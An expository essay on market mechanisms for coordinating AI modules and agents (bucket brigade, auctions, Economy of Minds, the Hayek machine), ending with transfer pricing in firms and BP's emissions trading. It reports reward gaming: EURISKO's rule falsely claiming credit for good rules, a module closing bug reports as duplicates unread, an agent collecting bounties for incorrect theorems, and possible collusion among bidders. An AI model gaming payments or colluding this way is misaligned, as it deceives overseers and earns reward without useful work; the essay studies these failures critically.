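Grefenstette (1988) explained in *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms* that the reward takes time to reach the first rule. Suppose three rules always act in the same order. Each starts with a strength of 100 and bids a tenth of its strength, and the last one receives a tenth of a reward of 1,000. After the first run, only the last rule has gained, rising to 190. In the second run it bids 19, which lifts the middle rule to 109. The first rule gains nothing until the third run, when it rises to only 100.9. If the sequence keeps repeating, all three strengths approach 1,000.

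A rule that acts in more than one situation causes a worse problem. In one of Grefenstette's tests, the same rule earned 1,000 in one situation and nothing in another. Because the rule had a single strength, it paid the rules that led to it the same amount in both situations. From one starting position, the program could take a route to a guaranteed 300 or a route to the situation where this rule earned nothing, and it took the second route more often.

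The bucket brigade's average reward was 526 out of a possible 650. A simpler scheme, which divided the final reward equally among all the rules that had taken part, averaged 628. On a harder problem with eight steps, the bucket brigade averaged 468 and the simpler scheme 632. These results depended on many settings that nobody had yet tuned carefully.

A module can avoid this mistake if its bid depends on the situation, because it can then bid high where it is likely to succeed and low where it isn't. Most later systems allow this, but in Economy of Minds, built by Qi and colleagues, each language-model agent keeps one fixed bid. These agents could repeat the mistake if their conditions for acting are too broad.

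### What each module earns

In a chain of sales, a module's profit is

profit = reward + payment from the next module − payment to the previous module

The reward here is what the module receives directly from the task, minus its running costs. Only the last module finishes the task, so for most modules the reward is negative and equal in size to their running costs.

Suppose modules A, B and C act in that order, their running costs are 10, 20 and 10 tokens, and the finished task earns 100. C can pay up to 90 for B's work without making a loss. If C pays that much, B can pay up to 70 for A's work, and A can then pay up to 60 for the right to start.

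| Module | Receives | Running cost | Value of acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| B | 90 | 20 | 70 |
| A | 70 | 10 | 60 |

If everyone pays these amounts, A's 60 goes to the owner of the task. The owner has then spent 40 in total, exactly what the work cost, and the modules have made no profit.

Modules built to make a profit will pay less for work than it is worth to them, and these reductions compound along a chain. The next table shows the effect when every buyer pays the same fraction of what the work is worth to it.

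| Fraction paid | C pays B | B pays A | A's value of acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90 | 70 | 60 |
| 80% | 72 | 41.6 | 31.6 |
| 50% | 45 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| 40% | 36 | 6.4 | −3.6 |

At 40 percent, A would lose money by starting, so the task never gets done even though it is worth 60 more than it costs. A longer chain would fail at a higher fraction. The scheme therefore needs a way to keep bids close to true values.

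### When honest bids lead to the best plan

In *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020), modules bid at every step in a second-price auction for the right to act on the current state of the task. The winner pays the second-highest bid, acts, and then sells the new state in the next auction for the highest bid.

Chang and colleagues proved that it is an equilibrium for every module to bid the total reward the system can expect if that module acts now and the best modules act afterwards. No module can then gain by changing its bid alone. The highest bidder is also the module that should act, so the system follows the best plan while each module maximizes its own gain on each sale. Eric Baum, whose Hayek machine also selected modules by their wealth, had noticed in 1996 that these were the right bids, but Chang and colleagues knew of no earlier proof that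 such a payment scheme would lead competing modules to make them.

The proof works backwards from the last step. C's value of 90 doesn't depend on any later bid, so under a second-price rule C does best by bidding 90. B can then count on receiving 90, which makes its value 70. The same reasoning applies to each earlier step.

Suppose a fourth module, D, could turn A's work directly into the finished product at a cost of 35. A's work is then worth 65 to D, so B outbids D with 70. B and C together can finish the job for 30, so the auction has selected the cheaper plan without any module having to compare the two.

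Honest bidding is only one possible equilibrium. Chang and colleagues give an example in which acting is worth 1 to one module and 2 to another, but the first bids 100 and the second bids 0. The first module wins and pays nothing. The second would have to pay 100 to displace it, so neither would gain by changing its bid, and the worse module keeps acting. For tasks with a fixed maximum number of steps, honest bidding is the only equilibrium left after repeatedly ruling out bids that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. But modules that learn by trial and error may not rule out bids this way.

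### Why the money balances only with clones

In the example with D, B pays 65 for A's work but A receives 70, so the market operator has to add 5. The gap can grow without limit. If B bids 500, it still pays only 65, while A receives 500. A would then pay far too much for the right to start, and might outbid a module with a better plan. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble.

They prevented it by giving every module at least one exact clone. B's clone also bids 70, so B pays the same 70 that A receives. B can no longer raise its bid without risk, because the clone's bid sets a realistic price.

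B's profit is now 90 − 20 − 70 = 0. Every other module also makes zero profit, because an exact clone always bids the winner's full value.

Chang and colleagues tested this on a chain of six positions, where modules competed to move the system left or right and the only reward, 0.8, was at the right-hand end. They compared three payment rules. When the seller received what the buyer paid, modules without clones learned to bid almost nothing. When the seller received the highest bid and the buyer paid the second-highest, bids stayed close to their proper values, but the module for moving left came to outbid the one for moving right. The system learned the correct route fastest when modules had clones, buyers paid the second-highest bid and sellers received the same amount.

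Clones also worked in a navigation task with three ready-made skills. After the modules learned to open a door and go to a green goal, the experimenters moved the reward to a blue one. The market adapted faster than a single controller choosing among the same skills, perhaps because each module could adjust its bids separately. These were small problems, and the modules' abilities were fixed in advance.

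### What happens when there is only one buyer

Gemp and colleagues argue that exact clones are unrealistic in a market with many owners. Owners have no reason to take part if they can't expect a profit, and cloning their own modules destroys their profit margin. They will also try to stop rivals from copying their modules.

The objection is much weaker inside a single company, which can copy its own modules freely and doesn't need any of them to make money. Running a second bidder also takes few extra resources, since only the winner does the work.

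Gemp and colleagues compared three auction rules for markets without clones. Suppose acting last is worth 90 to C and 80 to C's closest rival.

| Rule | C pays | B receives | If C has no rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | 80 | 90 | C pays 0 and the operator pays B 90 |
| Credit-conserving Vickrey | 80 | 80 | C pays 0 and B receives 0 |
| First-price | C's own bid | C's own bid | C bids almost 0 and B receives almost 0 |

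The last column shows a monopsony, a market with a single buyer, who can push the price down. If C pays almost nothing, B can't recover the 20 tokens it spends, so it stops bidding for A's work. A then has no buyer and stops too, which leaves C with nothing to finish.

C would do better to pay 35, since A and B need only 30 between them to cover their costs. C would then earn 55 on every task. The chain collapses because these modules consider only the gain on the current sale. A module that planned further ahead might keep the chain going, but it would also take nearly all the profit.

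Gemp and colleagues showed the collapse in a simulated translation market. Each module translated between two languages at its own cost, and a delivered translation earned $1. Translating directly from French to English cost $0.50, while translating through Spanish cost $0.02.

With one module for each pair of languages, the second-price market needed large subsidies, including $0.88 on a single sale. Under the other two rules, modules early in the chain couldn't cover their costs and went bankrupt. When they left, some of the remaining modules became the only buyers at their stage and cut their bids too, until the whole network failed.

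Adding a second module for each pair, with slightly different costs, fixed this. The market then found the cheapest route from French to Korean, through Spanish and English, for $0.04. Gemp and colleagues used the first-price rule in their later tests because it needs no subsidy and because they judged that the credit-conserving rule passed back too little payment when competition was imperfect.

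The way modules learned to bid also mattered. Two of the four learning methods failed with two competitors per stage and succeeded only with four:

- Thompson sampling estimated the bid needed to win and then chose randomly around that estimate. Even with a perfect estimate, it lost half the time, often to a module with higher costs.
- The Bayes-optimal method aimed for the largest expected profit and often bid below the amount it thought necessary. When it lost, the loss seemed to confirm its estimate, so it stopped learning before it found the right bid.

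### How much competition is enough

Trivedi and colleagues calculated how much value a first-price auction can lose when modules bid less than their true values. With no restriction on those values, the auction still achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63 percent, of the best possible value at equilibrium. If the modules' values are independent, the guarantee rises to about 86.5 percent.

Competition raises the general guarantee. If at least two modules always value the task at a fraction α or more of the expected top value, the auction achieves at least

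(1 − 1/*e*) + α/*e*

This gives the 82 percent guarantee for rivals at half the top value, and about 96 percent for rivals at nine tenths. The first step in the argument is that two such modules push the winning bid up to at least α, so no module worth less than α can win. The usual 63 percent guarantee then applies to the value above α.

The guarantee is sensitive to how often the modules reach nine tenths of the expected top value. If two modules do so on only 90 percent of tasks, rather than always, the guarantee drops back to 63 percent. It is about 74 percent with four such modules and about 84 percent with sixteen.

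These are worst cases, and a simulation with 110 language models did much better. Trivedi and colleagues used records of how the models had answered more than 30,000 questions to estimate each model's chance of answering correctly, then subtracted its cost. The auction achieved 99.2 percent of the best possible value, compared with 89.4 percent for sending each type of question to the model that was best at that type.

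However, the bidders had an estimate for each question, while the router had only the question's type. An orchestrator with the same estimates as the bidders could have chosen the highest one. The simulation therefore shows that strategic bidding wastes little, but not that an auction is better than such an orchestrator.

In a smaller test, the market lost more value when competition was weak. When one capable general model competed against three much weaker ones, the market lost up to 5.1 percent of the possible value. Replacing one of the weak models in a similar group with a second capable one reduced the loss to 0.8 percent.

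The operator can also supply the competition. Trivedi and colleagues consider a platform that enters its own model and always bids that model's true value. Suppose the company in the earlier example has a basic module that could do C's job with a value of 60. C must now pay at least 60 for B's work. B can cover its own cost of 20 and still pay A up to 40, which would leave A with 30 after its own costs. The chain keeps working, although C keeps a profit of up to 30.

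The guarantees cover a single auction for a single prompt, not a chain, and they concern only whether the right module wins. A sole bidder always wins, so by this measure a monopsony is perfectly efficient even if the buyer pays nothing. In a chain, the payment matters too, because it is the previous module's income. A chain would therefore also need guarantees about each auction's revenue, which Trivedi and colleagues leave to future work. They also warn that modules still learning to bid could do quite a bit worse than the equilibrium results suggest, or better.

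### Chains of language models

Gemp and colleagues then built markets from real language models. They kept the models fixed and trained a small network to bid on each model's behalf. Each network learned what the current state of the task was worth and how far below that value to bid. To help these networks, a separate language model, the assessor, read the task and the work so far and scored each agent's usefulness from 0 to 10.

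Their main test, News Market, used questions about 1,000 corporate and scientific scandals invented so that no model could answer from memory. The evidence was spread over four collections: encyclopedia articles, technical journals, news reports and social media posts. Two agents competed to search each collection, one with narrow queries and the other with broad ones. A sales agent could buy the collected evidence and write the final answer.

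The baseline was a single agent that could search all four collections itself and had the same eight-step limit. Costs in the table are per task and include the assessor.

| System | Success | Steps per task | Cost (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, Gemini-3.5-flash-lite | 48.4% | 3.23 | 0.035 |
| Single agent, Gemini-3.1-pro-preview | 78.8% | 4.37 | 1.060 |
| Market with mirror descent bidders | 73.4% | 3.12 | 0.102 |
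| Market with PPO bidders | 40.0% | 1.85 | 0.053 |

All the agents in the market used the cheaper model, Gemini-3.5-flash-lite, so the better market came close to the stronger model at about a tenth of its cost. That market still cost almost three times as much as the single agent on the cheaper model, and the assessor accounted for nearly half of the market's cost.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from trading. The assessor had access to the whole task at every step, and the designers instructed it to give the sales agent a score of 0 or 1 until the necessary facts were available, so they partly set the order of work themselves. The single agent had no assessor, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of bidding from the effect of a central model that recommends which agent should act next.

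The two versions of the market differed only in how the agents learned to bid. One used mirror descent, in which an agent bids a little less after winning and a little more after losing. The other used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, which here compared each profit with the agent's recent average. As competition increased, profit margins shrank, so even when a higher bid won, its profit fell below that average. The PPO agents therefore learned to bid too little, and their market did worse than a single agent using the same model.

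HotpotQA questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. In the market, ten agents each held one paragraph, and three others competed to write the answer. With mirror descent, the market succeeded on 85.0 percent of questions, only about as many as a single agent on the same model (84.8 percent) and fewer than one on the stronger model (91.2 percent). With PPO, it succeeded on 58.0 percent.

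The agents in the better HotpotQA market cost 0.019 cents per question, less than half the single agent's 0.042. Adding the assessor brought the total to 0.344 cents, about eight times the single agent's cost, so a company would have been better off without the market for this kind of question.

The third test used difficult mathematics problems from Omni-MATH, this time with PPO bidders, and gave a better result. Some agents proposed solutions, others checked them, and others revised them. A submitter could outbid the checkers and revisers and hand in the current answer, so work continued only while another agent valued further effort more than the submitter valued stopping.

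This auction solved 74.8 percent of the problems with an average of 0.28 revisions each. A language model instructed to decide when to revise solved 72.6 percent with 0.24 revisions, and always revising twice solved 71.8 percent. The differences were statistically significant but small, and the revision counts don't include the assessor's computation.

Gemp and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The market needs enough competition at each stage, and its bidders are short-sighted. Agents must work one after another, so the market can't divide a task among agents working at the same time. They also didn't test malicious bidding or collusion. Collusion could be a serious weakness, because if a chain depends on two competing buyers at each stage, those two could restore the monopsony by agreeing to bid low.

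### Training bids on the team's result

*Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that keeps the auction but gives agents no reason to bid low for their own profit. An agent's bid sets the share of the later value that it passes back to the agent before it. The highest bidder acts, and when the task ends, the system divides the reward from the last agent back to the first.

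Suppose A, B and C win their turns with bids of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, and the final reward is 100. C keeps 20 and passes back 80. B keeps 40 and passes back 40. A keeps 20, and the system discards the remaining 20. These amounts are training signals that determine how strongly each agent's model learns from what it did, so no agent builds up savings.

The system trains the bids differently, by going back to a turn where at least two agents wanted to act, making the winner bid low enough for the runner-up to act instead, and playing the task through to the end again. It then adjusts the original winner's model toward whichever bid led to the higher reward for the whole team. An agent therefore can't gain by bidding almost nothing to keep more of the credit.

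In the main test, three agents that specialized in gathering wood, mining and crafting had to make an iron pickaxe in the video game Minecraft. The team scored an average of 41.5 in 32 new game worlds, compared with 20.3 for a single model trained with the same amount of computation. During training, the version with learned bids reached about 42, while a version that divided the credit using random numbers reached about 31. A version in which the agents took turns reached 15. The learned bids therefore helped both to choose who acted and to divide the credit.

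Copying agents also caused none of the problems that clones cause in a market for profit. When Xu and colleagues ran four copies of each agent instead of one, the agents made a stone pickaxe within three attempts in 94 percent of worlds, up from 69 percent.

This approach requires rewinding the task and replaying it with a different agent. That is easy in a game or simulation, but much harder once an agent has sent an email or changed a customer's records. The approach also requires control over how every agent learns, which a company has over its own models but not over other firms' modules.

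## Selection by wealth: modules that prosper, go bankrupt and are copied

A market can also change which modules exist. If a system deletes modules that run out of money and makes altered copies of the ones that grow rich, its modules may improve even if nobody knows how to write better ones. The danger is that the system will also copy modules that earn money without being useful.

### EURISKO's parasites

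The AI program EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat developed in the early 1980s, had this problem even though it didn't use money. It consisted of rules of thumb for subjects such as war games and chip design. Some rules made new rules by altering old ones, and others scored rules for how interesting they were. Rules with higher scores got more processor time.

In one run, a rule got the maximum score by falsely adding its name to the list of creators of every rule that scored well. This worked because a rule counted as interesting if it had created interesting rules.

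Lenat limited the problem partly by moving some scoring rules to a protected level, where other rules couldn't alter them. Miller and Drexler objected that this works only if every scoring rule is protected, and those rules can then never improve. Banning rules from scoring themselves wouldn't be enough, because two rules could still prosper together if one gave the other high scores and got back part of the resulting resources as a kickback.

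Miller and Drexler traced the trouble to the scores, which a rule could hand out without giving anything up. They proposed replacing the scores with agoric money, which no rule can create. A rule that judges others then has to act as an investor, spending its own money to create new rules and earning royalties when other rules pay to use them. It loses money if it backs useless rules.

### The Hayek machine

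Eric Baum's Hayek machine, named after the economist, put these principles into practice. In the first version, each module was a simple rule that took a certain action when a certain condition held. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, replaced these rules with small programs that calculate their own bids. Their version works as follows:

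1. Each module simulates its actions on the current state of a puzzle and estimates what the resulting state would be worth. It bids that amount, or all its money if it has less.
2. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous winner and acts. It then collects any reward from the puzzle, plus the next winner's bid.
3. Every module pays a tiny tax on each instruction it runs, which favors efficient programs.
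4. A module with more than ten times the starting capital makes an altered copy of itself. It gives the copy its starting capital and later receives about a tenth of the copy's profits.
5. If a module's wealth falls below its starting capital, the system deletes it and returns the remaining money to its creator.

Suppose a module with 230 tokens makes a copy and gives it the starting capital of 20, leaving itself 210. If the copy buys the puzzle for 12 and sells it for 15, it has 23 tokens and owes its creator 0.3. If it sells the puzzle for only 11, it has 19, so the system deletes it and returns the 19 to the creator, who has lost 1 token.

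The main test was Blocks World, a puzzle with four stacks of colored blocks. The first stack is a pattern, and the modules must copy it by moving blocks among the other three, one at a time and only from the top. They receive a reward only if the copy is correct when one of them signals that it is finished.

When the system was given a ready-made function that counts the correctly placed blocks, its best run solved almost 90 percent of problems with patterns 200 blocks high. More than 1,000 modules had evolved, mainly of three types: "cleaners" removed wrong blocks from the copy, "stackers" tried different ways of adding the right ones, and "closers" declared the job finished. Bids rose with the number of correct blocks, so the module that made the most progress usually won.

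Without the counting function, the system solved problems about 50 blocks high. The best rival method Baum and Durdanovic tried, a neural network, reached only eight blocks, even with the counting function and an easier version of the task. The function therefore explains part of the 200-block result but not the system's lead over other methods.

The machine did less well on other puzzles. It solved 80 percent of Rubik's cubes scrambled with 20 quarter-turns but only 40 percent of those scrambled with 30, and then stopped improving. On Rush Hour, a sliding-car game with 40 puzzles, a typical run could solve about five at a time and the best run nine. Baum and Durdanovic explained that further progress on the cube eventually needed a long piece of new code all at once, which random alterations were very unlikely to produce.

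### Why money has to be conserved

In *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996), Baum argued that under the right price system, a new module can establish itself only if it is expected to do better than its direct competitors. His later paper with Durdanovic explains why. If money is conserved and modules accept only profitable trades, a newcomer can earn money only by increasing the total reward the system receives from outside, not at the other modules' expense. Modules that accept bad trades go broke, so careful ones should eventually take over.

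The argument also requires secure property. In the Hayek machine, one module at a time owns the whole puzzle, and only the owner can act on it or collect a reward. The owner can keep the puzzle by outbidding every other module, which costs it nothing because it pays itself.

Holland's earlier rule systems had no single owner, and rules that were active when a reward arrived usually shared it. Suppose three rules share a reward of 90, receiving 30 each. If a fourth rule interferes and lowers the total reward to 80, it still receives 20, so it prospers despite the harm it does.

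Baum and Durdanovic tested the argument by breaking their own rules:

- When newcomers received money from outside the system instead of from their creators, the modules learned to exploit the new money and stopped cooperating on the puzzles. Programming errors that created money had the same effect.
- When the tax was too high, money drained away and the modules became little better than random programs.
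- When a lottery weighted by bids chose the winner of each auction, an owner could no longer be sure of keeping the puzzle. The system never solved more than six blocks, even with the counting function.

These failures are good evidence that the details of payment and ownership matter, but they don't show that the right rules are enough. A later test by other researchers was less encouraging.

Baum and Durdanovic reported that a version called Hayek4 learned to solve Blocks World problems of any size. Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber rebuilt it in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* (2001). They found it hard to reproduce and wrote that keeping it stable "still seems to remain an art".

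Kwee and colleagues first installed five rules that Baum and Durdanovic had reported as a complete solution to the puzzle. The system reached 20 blocks within 800 problems with copying switched off, but progressed much more slowly with copying on, even though the copies contained no random changes. Kwee and colleagues thought this was probably because newcomers always won their auctions and disrupted a set of rules that already worked together. Baum and Durdanovic had also noticed that newcomers often caused failures, and excluded those attempts when scoring their system.

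When the system had to find the rules by itself, it usually got no further than problems with about five blocks, though Kwee and colleagues had changed some details, such as paying the same reward for every problem. Their market did solve a small maze that required one bit of memory. The population grew to 1,000 modules or more and then shrank to eight, which together solved the maze from either starting point.

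### Economy of Minds

Economy of Minds, which Qi and colleagues released in June 2026, applies the same ideas to language-model agents. All the agents use one unchanging model and differ only in their written instructions, their bids and their wealth. During training, the system works as follows:

1. At each step, every agent reads the current state of the task. Its instructions include a trigger, a description of when it should act, and the model decides whether the trigger applies.
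2. Among the agents whose triggers apply, the one with the highest fixed bid acts. Payments pass back along the chain as in the bucket brigade, and the last agent to act receives the reward for the task.
3. All agents pay a regular charge for staying in the population, and the system deletes any that run out of money.
4. The system adds new agents. Some are altered copies of the richest agent, which Qi and colleagues call exploitation. Others are failed agents with rewritten instructions, which they call exploration.
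5. The first time a newcomer's trigger applies, the system sets its bid slightly above the highest rival bid. That bid never changes.

The last rule guarantees every newcomer at least one trial. Suppose its rivals bid 3 and 5, so it bids 5.1. If acting brings in 6 tokens on average, it gains 0.9 each time and survives. If acting brings in only 4, it loses 1.1 each time, and a starting wealth of 10 runs out on its tenth win.

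Qi and colleagues prove that this process eventually pushes the highest surviving bid close to what acting is worth. Agents that bid too much go bankrupt, and newcomers outbid those that bid too little. However, the proof assumes that the same situations recur indefinitely and that good newcomers keep appearing. The finance agents trained on only 30 tasks, so their bids were probably still rough.

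In Economy of Minds, newcomers also receive their starting money from the system rather than from a parent, as they did in the version of the Hayek machine that failed. An established agent could therefore survive on overpayments from newcomers. There is a partial safeguard. If an agent goes bankrupt during a task, the system deletes it, restores the other agents' balances and runs the task again. The other agents lose what the bankrupt agent overpaid them during that task, but keep what it overpaid them on earlier tasks.

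Bankruptcy is also a limited defence against agents that collude. Payments within a group cancel out, so the group can survive as long as it doesn't lose money to the rest of the system, as Qi and colleagues acknowledge.

### How much the market contributed

Qi and colleagues tested the system on five kinds of task. Most of its agents were deliberately limited, for example to one tool or very short answers, while the single agents used for comparison could attempt the whole task.

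| Test | Economy of Minds | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition problems (Llama-3.1-8B) | 57.0% in the best run, 43.9% on average | 51.9% for one unrestricted agent |
| Questions about company filings | 60.0% after training | 45.0% for one agent, 50.0% for a group that debates |
| Open-ended science questions | 20.0% at best, 8.5% on average | 5.0% at best, 1.8% on average for GEA, another self-improving system |
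| Chip design (energy use × delay, lower is better) | 39.3 | 43.1 for one agent, 80.2 for DOSA, a specialized program |
| Cost of moving data between clouds (lower is better) | 657 at best, 673 on average | 930 for OpenEvolve, an AI system that evolves programs |

The MATH result is weaker than the 57.0 percent suggests, because the average run did worse than one unrestricted agent. The agents still improved a lot from 15.9 percent before training, but much of that improvement made up for the designers' limit on each agent, which could write only a short passage at a time.

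The finance and science tests had only 20 questions each, so one question was worth 5 points. In finance, the market beat the debating group by two questions. In chip design, a single agent with the same model achieved about nine tenths of the improvement over DOSA.

The data-transfer result is stronger. The market's average cost was well below OpenEvolve's, and repeated attempts by a group of agents without selection got the cost down only to 999. OpenEvolve ran for 300 rounds and the market for 30, but a single market round could include more than 20 actions, so these counts don't show which used less computing. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026), an article from the Harvard institute where some of the researchers work, reports that the researchers still plan to compare markets and single models on equal computing budgets, and that the populations so far have had only 10 to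 17 agents.

To find out which parts of the design mattered, Qi and colleagues removed them one at a time on the finance test:

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full system | 52.5% |
| No auctions | 48.0% |
| No copying of rich agents | 33.5% |
| No repair of failed agents | 26.0% |

Removing the auctions lowered the score by 4.5 points, a difference of less than one question, while removing the repair of failed agents lowered it by 26.5. Replacing agents therefore seems to have mattered much more than bidding. The last two versions did worse than the untrained population, which scored 45 percent. Perhaps bankruptcy removed useful specialists faster than the remaining method could replace them.

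It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from wealth. A language model that reads about a failure and rewrites an agent's instructions might improve them even if no one tracked the agents' wealth. Choosing parents at random would be a useful control, and *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) includes one in an experiment with 20 agents that answer arithmetic problems. In one version, the parents of new agents come from the five most profitable survivors, and in the other they come from the whole population.

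In the science test, for example, the executor, an agent that carried out calculations, started with four general instructions. After several generations it had eight, including comparing the number of equations with the number of unknowns and putting the answer back into the original equations. Its descendants contributed to nine of the eleven successful training tasks.

As the executor took on more checks, the separate verifier sometimes became unnecessary. An early success took ten steps, three of them by a verifier, while a later one took three steps and used no verifier. Dropping the verifier saves money but removes an independent check, and an executor may overlook its own mistakes.

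Qi and colleagues also asked whether one agent would take over. On the finance test, they added a generalist with all four tools to a population of agents with one tool each. The generalist multiplied briefly around the eleventh and twelfth tasks, then fell back to a single agent, while two kinds of specialist grew to between five and eight agents each. Qi and colleagues think the generalist lost because its instructions had to cover too many different jobs. The specialists' instructions became increasingly precise about one tool.

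This result makes it less likely that access to every tool is enough to give an agent a monopoly. But the generalist used the same language model as its rivals, so the result may not hold if one agent has a much better model.

### When the payment is for the wrong thing

Selection favors the most profitable modules, so it improves the work only if the payments reward good work. Suppose a company pays 10 tokens for every bug report a module closes. Module A spends 6 tokens fixing the bug. Module B spends 1 token marking the report as a duplicate without reading it. A makes a profit of 4 tokens per report and B makes 9, so selection favors B.

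If the system copies a module each time it earns 100 tokens, A needs 25 reports for each copy and B needs 12. If there are plenty of reports and each module handles one per hour, after 100 hours A has become 16 modules and B has become 256.

Conserved money and secure property don't prevent this, because the fault is in what the company pays for. B hasn't created money or taken another module's property, and it has brought in more income from outside, as Baum argues a successful newcomer must.

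Mathematics looks like a safer place for such a market, because a computer can check every proof. Brown, Kaliszyk and Urban (2026), in *Agent Hunt*, had four AI agents compete for bounties by turning part of a topology textbook into computer-checkable proofs. The experiment had no copying or bankruptcy, but it shows several ways that payment can go wrong:

- Exercises were badly underpriced. The bounties depended on the estimated length of the textbook proof, and exercises usually don't have one. One agent wrote 800 lines for 10 tokens, after which the researchers told the agents to avoid exercises as much as possible.
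- One agent had written 3,716 lines of an almost complete proof without reserving the theorem. Another agent replaced them with a complete proof and took the bounty, so the payment didn't reflect who had done the work.
- A third agent used the wrong version of the proof checker, submitted incorrect theorems and collected bounties for them.

Brown and colleagues fixed the theorem statements in advance so that agents couldn't make them easier to prove. They also added programs to check the accounts, and improved these programs after the first version missed some violations.

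Even the right proof checker can have bugs. In an online discussion of *Agora*, a different proof market unrelated to the task-bidding system of the same name, one participant recalled that someone had won a bitcoin by exploiting a bug in a checker to "prove" a hard theorem. The market's developers planned to compare agents by profit, as a "proxy for performance", but accepted that they first needed stronger protection against such exploits.

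*Market Incentivization for Theorem Proving with LLM Agents* (Constantine, Pan and Ganesh, 2026) combines a proof market with selection, so that groups of agents evolve according to their profits and losses. Its preliminary study tests whether this produces more profitable populations. A population might become more profitable by proving more theorems or just by getting better at finding overpriced ones.

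Selection also makes it more urgent to catch payment mistakes. Brown and colleagues found the incorrect theorems in manual checks they made several times a day, and reset the agent's balance. If their market had copied its richest agents every hour, several copies with the same faulty setup might have been working by then. An operator therefore has to check work before the system copies the modules that did it, or record each module's descendants so that it can remove them too.

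## Transfer prices and internal markets in firms

Firms ran markets among their own parts long before anyone proposed doing so with AI. A carmaker's engine division may sell engines to the company's assembly plants, with each division reporting its own profit. Accountants call the price one division charges another the transfer price. Division managers have careers and bonuses to protect, so firms can show how internal prices work among self-interested parts with a single owner.

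### The right price between two divisions

*On the Economics of Transfer Pricing* (Hirshleifer, 1956) gave the classic rule. The selling division should charge the market price if the good has a competitive outside market, and otherwise its marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit.

Suppose an upstream division makes a component for $20, and a downstream division turns each component into one finished product at no further cost. To sell *Q* products, the downstream division must charge a price of *P* = 100 − *Q*. If it pays *t* for each component, its profit is (100 − *Q* − *t*)*Q*, which is largest when *Q* = (100 − *t*)/2.

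| Transfer price | Units sold | Price to customers | Upstream profit | Downstream profit | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 40 | $60 | $0 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| $40 | 30 | $70 | $600 | $900 | $1,500 |
| $60 | 20 | $80 | $800 | $400 | $1,200 |

The firm earns most when the transfer price *t* equals the marginal cost of $20. If the upstream division can choose its own price, it will charge $60, because that maximizes its profit of (*t* − 20)(100 − *t*)/2. The firm then sells half as many units and earns $400 less.

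Economists call this a double mark-up, because each division adds its own profit margin. The downstream division treats $60 as the cost of a component, although making one costs the firm only $20. It therefore turns away customers the firm could have served at a profit.

An outside market changes the right transfer price because it changes what a component costs the firm. If the upstream division has limited capacity and can sell everything it makes to other companies for $50, the firm gives up a $50 sale for each component it uses itself. The downstream division should then pay $50.

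When the transfer price equals marginal cost, the upstream division makes no profit and may report a loss. If its factory has fixed costs of $500 a year, it will lose $500 while the firm makes $1,100. The textbook chapter *Transfer Pricing* notes that a division in this position may complain and ask for at least its average cost, even though a price based on marginal cost leads to the best decisions for the firm.

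A fixed annual fee can deal with the complaint. If the downstream division pays $900 a year plus $20 per component, the upstream division makes $400 and the downstream division $700. The fee doesn't depend on the number of components, so the firm still sells 40 units. But somebody has to set the fee, and each division will want a different one.

The rule also gives the upstream manager a reason to overstate costs. Headquarters rarely knows enough to calculate the marginal cost of every product, so it must rely on the division's figures. If the manager reports a cost of $60 instead of $20, the firm sells 20 units, just as if the division had set its own price, and the division receives $800 more than it needs.

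### What firms charge in practice

According to Baldenius and Reichelstein (2006), firms use various methods to set transfer prices, but most are based on market prices, costs or negotiation.

A market price is hard for either division to dispute, but many components have no outside market. When there is one, the firm may set the transfer price below the market price because an internal sale needs no advertising.

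Firms that base prices on cost may use average cost, variable cost plus a margin, or a standard cost calculated in advance. *Negotiated versus Cost-Based Transfer Pricing* models a standard cost calculated by the selling division, which nobody else can effectively dispute. The seller can then behave like a monopolist, so a price that appears to be based on cost may be the $60 price from the example.

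The managers can do better by negotiating a quantity as well as a price. Suppose they settle on 40 components at $40 each. The upstream division makes $800, the same as when it charged $60, while the downstream division's profit doubles from $400 to $800. If they agreed only on the $40 price, the downstream division would buy 30 components and the firm would make $100 less.

Negotiation can discourage investment, though. Suppose the upstream division could spend $300 on a machine that cuts the cost of a component from $20 to $10. The firm's maximum profit, before paying for the machine, would rise from $1,600 to $2,025, so the machine is worth buying. But if the divisions always split the profit equally, the upstream division gets only $212.50 of the $425 gain, so it doesn't buy the machine. This is called the hold-up problem. Once a division has paid for an investment, its trading partner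 can bargain for part of the return.

A seller that sets its own price avoids this bargaining, but it sells fewer components, so it gains less from lowering the cost of each one. In the example, its gain from the machine is again $212.50. The seller doesn't buy the machine under either method, but the firm makes $1,600 with negotiation and $1,200 when the seller sets the price. *Negotiated versus Cost-Based Transfer Pricing* similarly found that negotiation often works better, because the sales lost to monopoly pricing generally outweigh the benefit of avoiding hold-up.

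Taxes complicate the choice further. *Use Weighted Averages to Determine Transfer Pricing*, from Stanford Graduate School of Business, gives the example of Ford shipping German-built engines to Mexico, where corporate taxes are lower. Ford might want a low transfer price so more of its profit appears in Mexico, but managers in Germany might then feel cheated out of their bonuses.

Foss (2001), in *Selective Intervention and Internal Hybrids*, notes that Robert Eccles and other researchers studied the incentive problems of transfer prices in the 1980s and early 1990s. Some firms have nevertheless gone further than pricing components and built whole internal markets.

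### BP's market for emissions

In 1998 the oil company BP set out to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 10 percent below their 1990 level by 2010. It gave each business unit permits to emit a certain amount and let the units trade them. A unit that could reduce its emissions cheaply could sell permits to one that couldn't. The market started with 12 units and had grown to 112 by 2001.

BP met its target by the end of 2001, nine years early. It also estimated that it had saved more than $650 million by using energy more efficiently and selling gas it would previously have released or burned off. For *BP's emissions trading system*, Victor and House (2006) interviewed managers and traders to find out how much of this success came from trading.

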